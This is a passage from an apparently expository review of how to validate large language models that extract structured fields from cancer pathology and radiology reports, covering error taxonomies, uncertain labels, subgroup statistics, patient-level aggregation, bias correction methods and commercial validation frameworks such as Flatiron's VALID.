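Breaking the score down by field is quick and often shows where many of the errors are. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports an accuracy of 83.6% on radiation oncology notes used to develop the prompt. The LLM was 98% accurate on the planned start date of treatment but only 17% accurate on the date of one follow-up assessment.

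The next step is to list every mismatch between the model and the reference. If there are too many to read, researchers should sample false positives and false negatives separately, since the two often have different causes. If a given cause accounts for 5% of all errors, a random sample of 60 errors has a 95% chance of including at least one from that cause. If the team reads 50 of 400 false positives and all 50 false negatives, each sampled false positive has to count eight times in the totals.

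Hein and colleagues gave each discrepancy three labels:

- **Source:** whether the LLM, the annotators or the instructions were at fault. If a surgeon removes a kidney together with the adrenal gland, for example, "kidney" and "kidney and adrenal gland" are both reasonable answers until the instructions define the field.
- **Severity:** major if the error is clinically significant, otherwise minor.
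- **Context:** the kind of difficulty, such as medical history or a result that the report does not link to a specimen.

A clinician should judge each error's severity without knowing which model made it, and a second clinician should independently judge at least a sample. Hein and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers, so another team might have counted more or fewer than 14 major errors.

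Papers should report the number of errors per 1,000 reports, broken down by both cause and severity. Percentages of all errors can mislead. If a developer fixes every formatting error, negation errors become a larger share of the total even though their number has not changed.

LLMs can help classify extraction errors but are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had people classify 1,187 errors that four extraction systems made on notes from three hospitals. The best of six LLMs, GPT-4o, reproduced these classifications with an F1 of 0.51 for 26 categories and 0.64 for 15.

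### Common causes

The table gives an invented sentence for each of seven common causes, with a wrong value that a model might return.

| Cause | Sentence in the report | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | No evidence of lymphovascular or perineural invasion. | Perineural invasion: present |
| Hedging | Soft tissue thickening at the surgical site, cannot exclude recurrence. | Recurrence: yes |
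| Past or family history | Benign ovarian cyst; mother had ovarian cancer at 52. | Diagnosis: ovarian cancer |
| Wrong side or specimen | A. Left breast: fibroadenoma. B. Right breast: invasive carcinoma. | Side of cancer: left |
| Corrected addendum | Addendum: HER2 is negative, not positive as first reported. | HER2: positive |
| Invented value | Invasive ductal carcinoma, 1.8 cm, margins clear. | Grade: 2 |
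| Invalid format | Two of fourteen lymph nodes contain carcinoma. | Positive nodes: "2/14", where the database accepts only a whole number |

The three most frequent causes of error in the MedError collection were negation, facts that the text only implies, and mentions that should not count. Those notes concerned daily functioning, mental state and social circumstances, so the proportions may be quite different in cancer reports. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* gives a harder example of negation, in which a patient denies a family history of heart disease but then mentions a grandfather's heart attack. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with human experts on 49 ultrasound reports. The experts did better on negation and clinical terms, but worse on date formats and on splitting measurements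 into their parts. This suggests that human reviewers should concentrate on fields that need interpretation, and that simple software checks could catch many of the formatting errors.

In the kidney study, medical history led to both false alarms and missed cases. Hein and colleagues ran their finished system on 2,297 other reports, and its F1 for metastatic kidney cancer was 0.97. It missed only two cases but raised 14 false alarms. Six came from misread medical history, five from tumours that had grown directly into neighbouring tissue, and three from confusion between regional and distant lymph nodes. For clear cell carcinoma, the most common subtype, the system missed 32 cases, and in 28 of them it had made too little use of the patient's history.

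The team had run into this trade-off while writing the prompt. They told the LLM to focus on the current specimen and not on past history, and it then ignored history that the pathologist was relying on. Hein calls this "malicious compliance". A revised instruction let the LLM use a known diagnosis if the current specimen was consistent with it. The team's pathologist also had to explain that "consistent with" expresses more certainty in a pathology report than in ordinary English.

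Five reports, all consultations on material from other hospitals, produced a disproportionate share of the minor errors in staining results. These reports linked only some of the test results to a specimen, and the LLM tended to copy the unlinked results to every specimen with similar histology. Hein and colleagues counted such a copying error as minor if the specimens contained the same cancer and major if one was benign.

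The system handled at least some addenda correctly. In 27 cases its answer was right and the hospital's existing structured data needed correcting, for instance because an addendum had changed the result.

Formatting errors are often trivial. In the last round of development, 15 of the 28 remaining formatting errors occurred because the model wrote "diffusely" instead of "diffuse". Software that restricts the model to permitted values can prevent many of these errors, but it can also turn an obvious failure into a plausible wrong value.

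### Values that are not in the report

An invented value is harder to spot than an invalid one because it looks like any other entry. *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data* counts invented values separately from values that differed from the reference. Its table includes only wrong values extracted with confidence above the study's threshold.

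| Reports | Model | Invented | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echocardiography | BioClinicalBERT | 38 | 13 |
| Echocardiography | BART-Large-CNN | 39 | 9 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | BioClinicalBERT | 22 | 41 |
| Cardiac catheterisation | BART-Large-CNN | 15 | 33 |

The balance between the two kinds of error depended far more on the type of report than on the model, so a hospital can't assume a model that rarely invents values in pathology reports will be equally safe on radiology reports.

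A low PPV is only indirect evidence that a model invents values. Jain and colleagues did not count invented values, but they suggest that a low PPV may indicate a higher risk of them. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini had a PPV of 56% to 60% for HER2, but some of those false positives could equally be real results that the model misread. A more direct check is to have the model quote the passage behind each value and use software to confirm that the quotation appears in the report. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the value.

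### Hedged wording and "uncertain" labels

Radiologists often cannot tell from a scan whether a cancer has spread or returned, and they word their reports accordingly. Dykstra, Tsao and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotyping Prostate Cancer in a National Health System Using Large Language Models*, extracted 30 items from reports produced at more than 130 US Veterans Affairs facilities. Accuracy on the pathology items was nearly perfect, but PPV for metastases depended on the scan:

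| Scan | PPV for lymph node and bone metastases |
|---|---|
| PSMA PET/CT, which uses a tracer that binds to prostate cancer cells | 97.9% to 100% |
| CT | 88.0% to 90.3% |
| Pelvic MRI | 84.2% to 86.4% |

Dykstra and colleagues attribute the lower values largely to ambiguous language. This is plausible because a lesion that takes up the tracer probably leaves the radiologist with less doubt. Differences in prevalence could also explain some of the gap. The samples are also small. The 100% value for lymph nodes on PET/CT has a confidence interval that starts at 93.5%, which implies only about 55 flagged reports.

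One solution is to add a third label for uncertain findings. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, Jo, Park and Sim (2026) did this for 288,076 CT reports from a hospital in Seoul. They tested the model on 300 reports for recurrence and 300 for metastasis, with 100 per label in each set, and scored it in three ways.

| Treatment of uncertain reports | Accuracy, recurrence | Accuracy, metastasis |
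|---|---|---|
| Separate label | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Counted as negative | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| Left out | 100% | 99.0% |

From these figures a reader can work out which labels the model confused:

| Labels confused | Recurrence | Metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | 0 | 2 |
| Positive and uncertain | 2 | 8 |
| Negative and uncertain | 6 | 5 |
| All errors | 8 | 15 |

Of the 23 errors, 21 involved the uncertain label. A study that dropped ambiguous reports would have found almost no errors, although such reports would still turn up in daily use. The reference labels are also least reliable for these reports, because a single physician assigned them, consulting a radiologist on difficult ones.

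How uncertain reports are counted matters even more for the resulting database. Across all the reports, the model labelled 26,376 as positive for metastasis and 19,922 as uncertain. Counting the uncertain ones as positive would raise the number of positives by 76%, a much larger change than the model's errors are likely to cause. Storing "uncertain" as its own value lets staff checking for missed follow-ups include these reports and researchers counting confirmed metastases exclude them.

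An average can also make the uncertain label look easier than it is. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* compares three labelling tools on 687 reports and 14 findings. The LLM had an average F1 of 0.90 for positive, negative and uncertain labels, but 0.87 for positive and negative labels alone. If the three labels have equal weight in the average, the F1 for "uncertain", the most ambiguous label, would be about 0.96.

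This is probably because the study used weighted F1, which also counts correctly not choosing a label as a success. If 3% of reports are uncertain about a finding, a tool that never assigns "uncertain" has a weighted F1 of about 0.96 on that label. Including uncertain labels lowered the score only for pneumonia, where it did so for all three tools. Studies should therefore report sensitivity and PPV separately for "uncertain", or publish the full confusion matrix for the three labels.

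### Should a score weight errors by severity?

Counting errors by severity gives at least two numbers per model, and these may rank the models differently. Suppose that for every 1,000 reports, model C makes 30 minor errors and 2 major ones, while model D makes 10 minor and 5 major. A severity-weighted score multiplies the number of major errors by a weight *w* and adds the number of minor ones, so C scores 30 + 2*w* and D scores 10 + 5*w*, where lower is better. Such a score reflects harm better than a plain count does, and it lets a hospital choose a model by a rule fixed in advance.

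Critics object that the weights are subjective. In this example D ranks higher if *w* is 5 and C ranks higher if *w* is 10, and it is hard to prove that either weight is correct. Even whether an error is major or minor depends on how the extracted data will be used. Hein and colleagues give the example of CA-IX, a protein whose staining pattern helps to distinguish subtypes of kidney cancer. Confusing a "box-like" pattern with a "cup-like" one would be a major error in a study of those subtypes, but it could be minor in a study of oncocytoma, a benign tumour that normally does not stain for CA-IX.

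The objection is a good reason not to publish only a weighted score, but it doesn't favour plain F1. F1 also has weights, because it counts every error as equally serious, which few clinicians would defend. The most useful result is the number of errors at each severity, together with the weight at which the ranking changes. Here that weight is 6.7, so a hospital that considers one major error as bad as ten minor ones should choose C. A team that needs a single score should have clinicians set the weights before anyone sees the results.

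Automating the severity judgement is risky. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested eight LLMs on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Half of the pairs had clinically significant differences and half had only harmless ones. With a single prompt, GPT-5.1 recognised 98.5% of the significant differences but only 42.5% of the harmless ones. If 10 of 100 discrepancies mattered, it could rate as many as 62 as significant, and the severity-weighted score would be little better than a plain count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did well on both, at 91.5% and 84.0%. Asking models to list the differences before rating their severity helped some and hurt others. The test used whole reports rather than extracted fields, but a hospital that uses an LLM to grade extraction errors should still check it on harmless discrepancies as well as serious ones.

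### Comparing groups of reports and patients

A model can work well on average but badly for one cancer type, one source of reports or one group of patients. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results and state how many true cases each contains. Running independent tests on 12 groups at the 5% level gives about a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even when there are no real differences.

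Sensitivity and specificity are better for these comparisons than PPV or F1, which depend on the prevalence in each group. In the Seoul data, the model labelled 14.4% of breast cancer reports and 1.1% of neurological tumour reports as positive for metastasis. If those shares were the true prevalences, a model with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity in both groups would have a PPV of 89% in the first and 35% in the second.

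Groups can also differ in more than one way. Saukkoriipi and colleagues divided their questions into quarters by the length of the patient's record. Llama 3.1 70B was 96.4% accurate in the shortest quarter and 93.8% in the longest, but the quarters also contained different patients and questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The cause was clear for a Finnish-language model, which fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded the amount of text it could process. Comparisons between men and women have a similar problem because the two groups have different mixes of cancers. Comparing them within one cancer type removes most of this problem.

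Jo and colleagues report consistently high accuracy across sex, age and cancer type, but they tested only 300 reports per outcome, so the evidence is weak for small groups. Breast cancer accounts for 4.5% of the hospital's reports, so a proportional sample would contain about 13 breast cancer reports. The researchers merged the less common cancers for this reason. Even the difference in accuracy between men and women would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, if the sample had the same mix as the hospital's reports and the model was about 95% accurate.

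Perfect scores in small groups deserve the same caution. Hein and colleagues report an F1 of 1.00 for two rare kidney cancer subtypes, but with only 8 and 10 cases, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity extend down to 68% and 72%. These two subtypes account for a third of the macro-averaged F1 of 0.99.

A small difference in error rates between small groups may be due to chance. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates of 25.1% for pancreatic cancer and 26.9% for breast cancer, with 20 patients in each group, and recommends tuning or filtering for each cancer. The published figures imply about 2,000 extracted attributes per group. Even if these were all independent, the 1.8-point difference would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, and the true margin is probably wider.

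The smaller group largely determines how precise a comparison can be. Suppose a model finds 380 of 400 breast cancer metastases (95%) and 17 of 20 sarcoma metastases (85%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 0.081

so the 95% interval runs from about 6 points in favour of sarcoma to 26 points in favour of breast cancer. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 sarcoma cases, and adding another 1,000 breast cancer cases would hardly narrow the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference of this kind, the researchers would need about 140 true cases in each group. For a rare cancer, that usually means collecting reports from several hospitals.

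## From single reports to patient records and research results

Most validation studies measure accuracy on individual reports, but registries and researchers need one record per patient. Each record may draw on dozens of reports that repeat, update or contradict each other. A model that is accurate on single reports can therefore produce many wrong patient records, and those errors can change the result of a study.

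### Combining reports into one record

Suppose a patient record has eight fields and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all eight fields are right in 0.95^8, or 66%, of records. At 99% accuracy per field the share is 92%, and at 90% it is 43%. In practice errors cluster in difficult records, so more records are fully correct than if errors were independent. But the share of fully correct records cannot exceed the accuracy of the least accurate field.

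A patient-level field also needs a rule for combining reports. A hospital might record a metastasis if the model finds one in any report. With a specificity of 95% per report and ten reports per patient, 40% of patients without metastases would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10). Requiring the finding in two reports would lower this to 9%, but it would miss most patients whose metastasis appears in only one report. These figures again assume independent errors. Doctors often copy text from one report to the next, so a misleading sentence can cause the same false alarm twice, which makes the two-report rule less effective.

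The date of first progression is especially prone to error, because a single false alarm can make it too early. If a patient has a scan every three months and the cancer progresses at month 12, any of the three earlier scans could be wrongly recorded as showing progression. With a false-positive rate of 5% per scan, this would happen to 14% of such patients. *From manual clinical criteria to machine learning algorithms* reports on 92 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Software that read their radiology reports found progression in 78% of patients, compared with 99% when people applied clinical guidelines to the whole record. The software also dated progression 6.9 months earlier on average. False alarms on early scans may explain part of that gap, but the guidelines also use information that radiology reports lack.

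Cohen (2025) points out in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that even small date errors can put events in the wrong order. If a patient was diagnosed on 3 March and began treatment on 10 March, an extracted diagnosis date of 12 March puts the treatment before the diagnosis. A program that looks for the first treatment after diagnosis would then skip it and return the second.

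Tests with one document per patient avoid these problems. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) generated 240 letters, each about a different invented lung cancer patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted most fields with more than 98% accuracy, and survival curves from its output were statistically indistinguishable from the true ones. This is good evidence that an LLM can work out survival times from a letter that contains all the dates, but the model never had to reconcile two reports.

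### The North Carolina registry study

Fuchs and colleagues ran a much more realistic test at UNC Health, a system of 16 hospitals, and published it in June 2026. They chose 5,939 patients with a first cancer of the liver, lung, breast, prostate, colon, ovary or uterus, diagnosed from April 2014 to December 2022. The reference standard was the hospital registry, in which certified registrars had coded each case from the full record.

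These patients had 1,688,432 reports, a median of 202 each. The researchers kept the five report types that two oncologists considered most relevant: pathology, radiology, operative notes, progress notes, and history and physical examination. They also dropped reports from more than 60 days before or more than 365 days after the diagnosis date in the registry. That left 304,199 reports, a median of 39 per patient. Each of the five LLMs received a patient's reports with the official code definitions and coding instructions, but no worked examples.

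| Fields | Possible values | Best models |
|---|---|---|
| Laterality, grade, summary stage | 7 to 9 | F1 about 0.8 |
| Primary site, nodes positive, nodes examined | 36 to 96 | F1 about 0.77 on average |
| Dates of diagnosis and first treatment | Any date | About 55% exact, 85% within 30 days |

The number of possible codes made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but GPT-OSS-120b was often close behind and did better on laterality and summary stage. Claude cost about 45 times as much to run. The two smallest models, Gemma 12b and LLaMA 3.1 8b, did much worse.

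When the reports gave no exact date, the better models usually returned only a month or year, while the smallest ones were more likely to guess an exact date. Both answers count as wrong, but a registrar can spot an incomplete date and would probably accept a plausible guess.

Fuchs and colleagues do not report how often all eight fields were right. If the six coded fields were each right 80% of the time, the two dates were each right 55% of the time, and errors were independent, 8% of records would be fully correct. The real share is probably higher because errors tend to occur in the same records, but it cannot be much above 55%.

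The design probably made the task easier than routine registry work, partly because all patients had their diagnosis and complete first course of treatment within the system. This is a sensible way to test extraction, since the answers should be somewhere in the record, but registrars also have to code patients who had an operation elsewhere.

The selection of reports is a bigger concern because it used the diagnosis date, which was one of the answers the model had to find. Registry software would not know that date in advance, so it would have to search the whole record or start from an estimate. The time window also removed reports on later recurrences, whose dates a model could mistake for the date of the original diagnosis. Even a date picked at random from the 426-day window would be within 30 days of the right one 14% of the time.

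The researchers also scored each field only on patients for whom every model returned a result. Some records were too long for some models, so this rule removed patients with a lot of text, who probably had more complicated care. The rule makes the comparison between models fair, but the scores describe an easier group than the original 5,939.

Other features of the study may have lowered the scores. The diagnosis date can differ between a registry, a pathology report and the electronic record, so some date errors may be disagreements between sources. The researchers used one general prompt, and newer models would probably do better. Still, an F1 of 0.8 is probably too optimistic for these models and this prompt in unselected patients.

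### How errors change a count

Researchers often use extracted data simply to count cases. In the example of 10,000 reports with a prevalence of 2%, a model with sensitivity and specificity of 95% flags 680 reports. A researcher who counted the flags would report a prevalence of 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. If *p* is the true prevalence, the apparent prevalence *q* is

*q* = *pSe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

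Solving this for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 2%. It fixes the total but does not identify which of the 680 flags are wrong, so it does not help anyone who needs a list of patients.

The correction also requires a very precise estimate of specificity when the finding is rare. Suppose the model left 475 of 500 negative reports unmarked, giving an estimated specificity of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 92.7% to 96.6%. The corrected prevalence is 3.7% at the upper limit and negative at the lower limit. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no cases to nearly twice the true number.

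Uncorrected counts can also understate a trend. If the true prevalence doubled from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged reports would rise only from 6.8% to 8.6%.

### Random and differential error

When a study compares groups of patients, the result also depends on which patients have the errors. Among patients with the same true value, errors are random, or non-differential, if they are equally likely whatever the patient's outcome, and differential if, for example, they are more likely in patients who died than in patients who survived.

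Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a biomarker. Within two years, 20% of these patients die, compared with 40% of the others. A model identifies the biomarker with sensitivity and specificity of 95%, so it flags 950 patients who have it and 450 who do not. The table shows how the comparison of death rates changes with the distribution of those 450 false positives.

| False alarms | Deaths, flagged patients | Deaths, other patients | Ratio |
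|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no missed cases | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.50 |
| Equally likely in both outcome groups | 26.4% | 39.9% | 0.66 |
| 8% of those who died, 3% of survivors | 34.1% | 38.6% | 0.88 |
| 1% of those who died, 7.7% of survivors | 16.1% | 41.6% | 0.39 |

The last three rows have the same confusion matrix and the same F1 of 0.79. Random error makes the biomarker look less important than it is, as it usually does in a simple comparison of two groups. Differential error can nearly erase the difference between the groups or exaggerate it.

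Extraction can easily produce differential error. Patients who live longer accumulate more reports, so a rule that accepts a finding from any report is more likely to produce a false positive for them. This would resemble the last row of the table. But very ill patients may have more scans and notes per month, which would have the opposite effect.

In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) studied 1,026 cancer patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy tissue. They asked whether patients with an existing autoimmune disease had more of these side effects. They used a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio based on diagnosis codes was 1.53 (95% interval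 1.12 to 2.09), which suggested that these patients did have more side effects. After reviewers had read all the charts, it was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29).

The codes for autoimmune disease identified only 26.3% of the true cases. Their accuracy was 92.2%, but answering "no" for every patient would have been just as accurate because only 80 had such a disease. The codes for side effects had a specificity of 33.3%. Random error in just one of the variables would normally have pulled the hazard ratio towards 1, so the errors in the two variables were probably related. Patients with many autoimmune codes before treatment may have continued to collect codes that resembled side effects. The data came from diagnosis codes, but an LLM could cause the same bias if it misread old autoimmune symptoms as new side effects.

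Survival studies usually estimate hazard ratios with the Cox model, which compares the patients who have an event at each point in time with everyone still at risk. Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, explains how different errors affect it:

| Error | Effect on the hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Events missed at the same rate in all patients and at all times | No bias, but less precision |
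| False events | Bias towards 1 |
| The same distortion of everyone's survival time | No bias, because the order of events stays the same |
| Date errors that differ between patients | Bias, because the order changes |

A correct hazard ratio does not guarantee a correct survival curve. If a model misses a fifth of progressions at random, the hazard ratio can still be right, but the median time to progression will be too long.

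### Correcting results with a labelled subsample

If the errors are random, researchers can estimate how much they shrink the difference between two groups and correct for it. In the biomarker example, 67.9% of flagged patients have the biomarker, compared with 0.6% of the others. That is a gap of 67.3 percentage points, instead of the 100 there would be without errors. The observed difference in deaths is 13.5 points, and dividing it by 0.673 gives the true difference of 20 points.

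Sondhi extends this idea to Cox models with several extracted variables, whose errors may be related. The data supplier labels a sample of patients and uses linear regression to predict each true variable from all the extracted ones. The regression slopes form a matrix **B**. The researcher, who sees only the extracted data, fits an ordinary Cox model and corrects its coefficients **β*** by

**β** = (**B**ᵀ)⁻¹**β***

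With a single variable, the method divides the coefficient by the slope. Sondhi tested it on simulated studies of 1,500 patients, with another 300 in the labelled sample. One yes/no variable, extracted with 76% accuracy, had a true hazard ratio of 1.65. The uncorrected estimate was about 1.28, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 3.8% of simulations. After correction, the estimate was about 1.62 and the interval contained the true value in 94.4% of simulations.

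The method is attractive because suppliers could publish **B** without releasing any patient's labels. But it assumes that the errors are unrelated to outcomes. In the third row of the biomarker table, dividing by 0.673 would give a difference of 6.7 points instead of 20. It also does not apply if an LLM extracted the outcome itself, such as progression, or if researchers used an extracted field to choose the patients. Many oncology studies do one or the other.

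Prediction-powered inference needs fewer assumptions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small labelled sample with model output for many more cases and still get valid confidence intervals, however poor the model is. For a prevalence, the estimate is

*λ* × (average model answer on unlabelled reports) + average of (true answer − *λ* × model answer) on labelled reports

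The second part measures the model's bias and removes it. The estimate uses only the labelled reports if *λ* is 0, and it uses the model's answers at full weight if *λ* is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the model is biased.

Suppose researchers label a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 reports. They would expect to find 10 true cases (2.0%), while the model would flag 34 (6.8%). With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 6.8% + (2.0% − 6.8%) = 2.0%. The table shows the expected margin of error, in percentage points, for this rare finding and for a finding present in half the reports.

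| Method | 2% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labelled reports only | ±1.2 | ±4.4 |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | ±2.0 | ±2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best *λ* | ±1.1 | ±2.1 |

The model's answers improve precision as much as about 1,700 extra labels would for the common finding, but only as much as about 150 would for the rare one. Giving them full weight for the rare finding makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them, because the model produces far more false positives than there are true cases. Prediction-powered inference therefore protects researchers from a bad model, but it saves much labelling only if the model is good at the task.

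Xie and colleagues adapted the method to survival studies in which both the outcome and an explanatory variable contain errors. To test it, they hid most of the chart-review labels and repeated the analysis 100 times. With both labels available for only about 15% of patients, the average estimates were close to those from the full chart review. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, the confidence interval was only 6.0% narrower for autoimmune disease, but 23.1% narrower for one group of drugs. Such gains may not always justify the extra complexity, but the comparison with the uncorrected hazard ratio of 1.53 is a strong reason to label some patients.

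All these methods need a labelled sample that represents the study's patients. Choosing the charts that are easiest to read would not produce one. Researchers can label a larger share of some groups, such as patients flagged for a rare finding, if they know each patient's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Flatiron Health and the VALID framework

Companies that sell extracted data have taken a different approach, which is to check whether the data reproduce results from human abstraction. The best-known example is VALID, from the US company Flatiron Health. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its three parts:

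- **Accuracy of each field.** Two people independently abstract the same patients, so that the LLM's errors can be compared with ordinary human disagreement.
- **Verification checks.** Software looks for contradictions and implausible values, such as a treatment before the diagnosis.
- **Replication.** Researchers run the same analysis on LLM-extracted and human-abstracted data, or compare the results with an outside source.

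Flatiron has a commercial interest in the outcome. It supplies cancer data for drug research, and the drug company Roche bought it for $2 billion in 2018, according to *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022). Cohen, who works at Flatiron, writes that VALID is partly meant to assure clients that the data suit their purposes. Only Flatiron employees wrote its two 2026 prostate cancer studies, which are conference abstracts with little detail on methods.

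Even so, the framework goes further than most academic validation studies. Cohen accepts that good field scores do not guarantee a correct research result, because accuracy may be lower for a particular drug or patient group and small errors can add up across fields. The framework therefore also uses replication to test the fields together.

The US study, *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers 373,524 patients. On test sets of 349 to 500 patients, the LLM's F1 was lower than that of human abstractors by 2.1% for the initial diagnosis and its date, 2.1% for metastatic diagnosis, and 0.5% for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. These gaps are small, but the abstract does not give the F1 scores themselves, so it is unclear how accurate either the LLM or the abstractors were.

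The UK study, *Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,901 patients. With a 30-day tolerance, F1 for the two diagnosis dates was within 2.6 and 2.3 percentage points of human performance. As a plausibility check, the researchers compared rates of prostate removal surgery, which doctors rarely offer once cancer has spread. As expected, the rate was lower among patients with metastases at diagnosis (0.3%) than among those whose metastases appeared later (15.2%).

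Both studies compared median survival in months, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Patients | LLM-derived data | Human-abstracted data |
|---|---|---|
| US, androgen receptor drugs | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| UK, androgen receptor drugs | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

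The UK figures measure survival from the metastatic diagnosis and the patient groups differ, so the UK and US figures are not comparable. Within each row, the results are close. The intervals are narrow, so the US difference of 0.9 months for androgen receptor drugs is probably not due to chance, but it would rarely change a conclusion.

Flatiron has also tested the extraction of progression, which is harder to extract than a diagnosis. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival from an LLM and human abstractors across 14 cancers. The protocol required the treating doctor to confirm the progression in a clinical note, so a radiology report alone was not enough. This may partly explain why the results look so much better than in the glioblastoma study, and a model given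 only radiology reports should not be expected to match them.

### What similar survival curves can miss

Similar survival curves are better evidence than a high F1 that a dataset suits the analysis. To get median survival right, the process has to select roughly the right patients, identify their treatment and date the start of follow-up. Large errors in any of these would often shift the curve.

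But errors can cancel out. Suppose a model dates metastasis three months too early in patients on drug A and three months too late in an equal number of patients on drug B. The combined survival curve could look almost right, while the comparison between the drugs would be off by six months. In a more extreme case, if a model shuffled biomarker results randomly among patients, overall survival and the prevalence of the biomarker would stay the same, but any link between the biomarker and survival would disappear.

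Sondhi, who co-wrote an earlier Flatiron replication study, criticises VALID on these grounds. Matching survival curves do not show that a Cox model with several extracted variables will give the right hazard ratios. The supplier also has to run the replication, so its result applies to the analyses the supplier chose and not necessarily to the one a customer wants. Cohen would presumably answer that researchers should run the replication for their own use and patient group. That is good advice, but a customer without human-abstracted data cannot follow it alone.

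*Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues, 2023), the earlier study, shows that a replication can establish little about small groups. It used older machine learning models on lung cancer records. One analysis covered patients with a ROS1 gene rearrangement, who made up 1.27% of the human-abstracted cohort and 1.24% of the machine-extracted one, or roughly 350 patients in each. Their median survival was 19.6 months in the first cohort (interval 17.3 to 28.2) and 18.2 months in the second (15.6 to 22.8).

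Both versions support the conclusion that patients with ROS1 lived longer, since median survival without it was about 11 months. But the intervals are too wide to show that the two datasets agree to within a month or two. A similar prevalence also doesn't show that both methods found the same patients. At a prevalence of 1%, about a third of the patients flagged by a model with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would not have ROS1, and including them would bring the group's survival closer to that of patients without it.

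Replication against human data also cannot reveal errors that the two datasets share. Benedum and colleagues trained their models on the work of Flatiron's abstractors, so a habitual mistake by the abstractors could carry over to the models. Both versions of the analysis also used the same source for deaths, which made similar survival curves more likely. LLMs do not need such training, but they read the same records as the abstractors. If a scan at another hospital showed that a patient's cancer had progressed and the record does not mention it, the LLM and the abstractor will both miss the progression.

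The UK comparison with the national cancer registry is especially useful because the registry collects its data separately. For stage III, one-year survival was 98.9% in the LLM-derived data and 97.7% in the registry; for stage IV, it was 85.4% and 84.3%. In 2021, 18.6% of patients in Flatiron's data had metastases at diagnosis, compared with 16.4% in the registry. Flatiron's hospitals may treat a larger share of patients with metastatic cancer. But a false-positive rate of 3.6% would also produce this gap if the true share in those hospitals was 16.4% and the LLM's sensitivity was 95%.

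## Setting an acceptance standard and checking the model in use

A hospital that wants to use an extraction model has to decide how good the model must be, test it on local reports and keep testing it after launch. The required performance depends on what people will do with the output, so the hospital cannot determine it from published scores alone.

### Which figure matters for which use

| Use | Most harmful error | Figure that needs a minimum |
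|---|---|---|
| Trial pre-screening, where staff read every flagged record | A missed candidate, because nobody will open that record | Sensitivity |
| Filling a patient's record without review | A wrong value that a doctor acts on | PPV |
| Cancer registry | Missed cases and false cases, which both distort the counts | Sensitivity and PPV |
| Research that compares groups | Errors that change the comparison | Bias in the final estimate |

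In pre-screening, PPV affects only how many records staff must read. Even with many false alarms, they read far fewer than they would without the model. In an unreviewed record, a blank is safer than a wrong value because a doctor who sees the blank can open the report, but only if the software shows it as "not extracted" rather than "no".

In research, which errors matter depends on the analysis. *Real-World Data* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on using health records and insurance claims in drug studies, gives the example of a risk ratio, for which high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity. Suppose a complication affects 4% of patients on one drug and 2% on another, a ratio of 2. A model with 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity flags 3.2% and 1.6% of patients, so the ratio is still 2. A model with perfect sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5.9%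 and 4.0%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Both results assume that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the two groups.

For rare outcomes, FDA describes another approach, in which researchers use a deliberately broad definition and people verify every case it flags. Verification removes the false positives, so the measure researchers still need is sensitivity.

### Setting a minimum for each field

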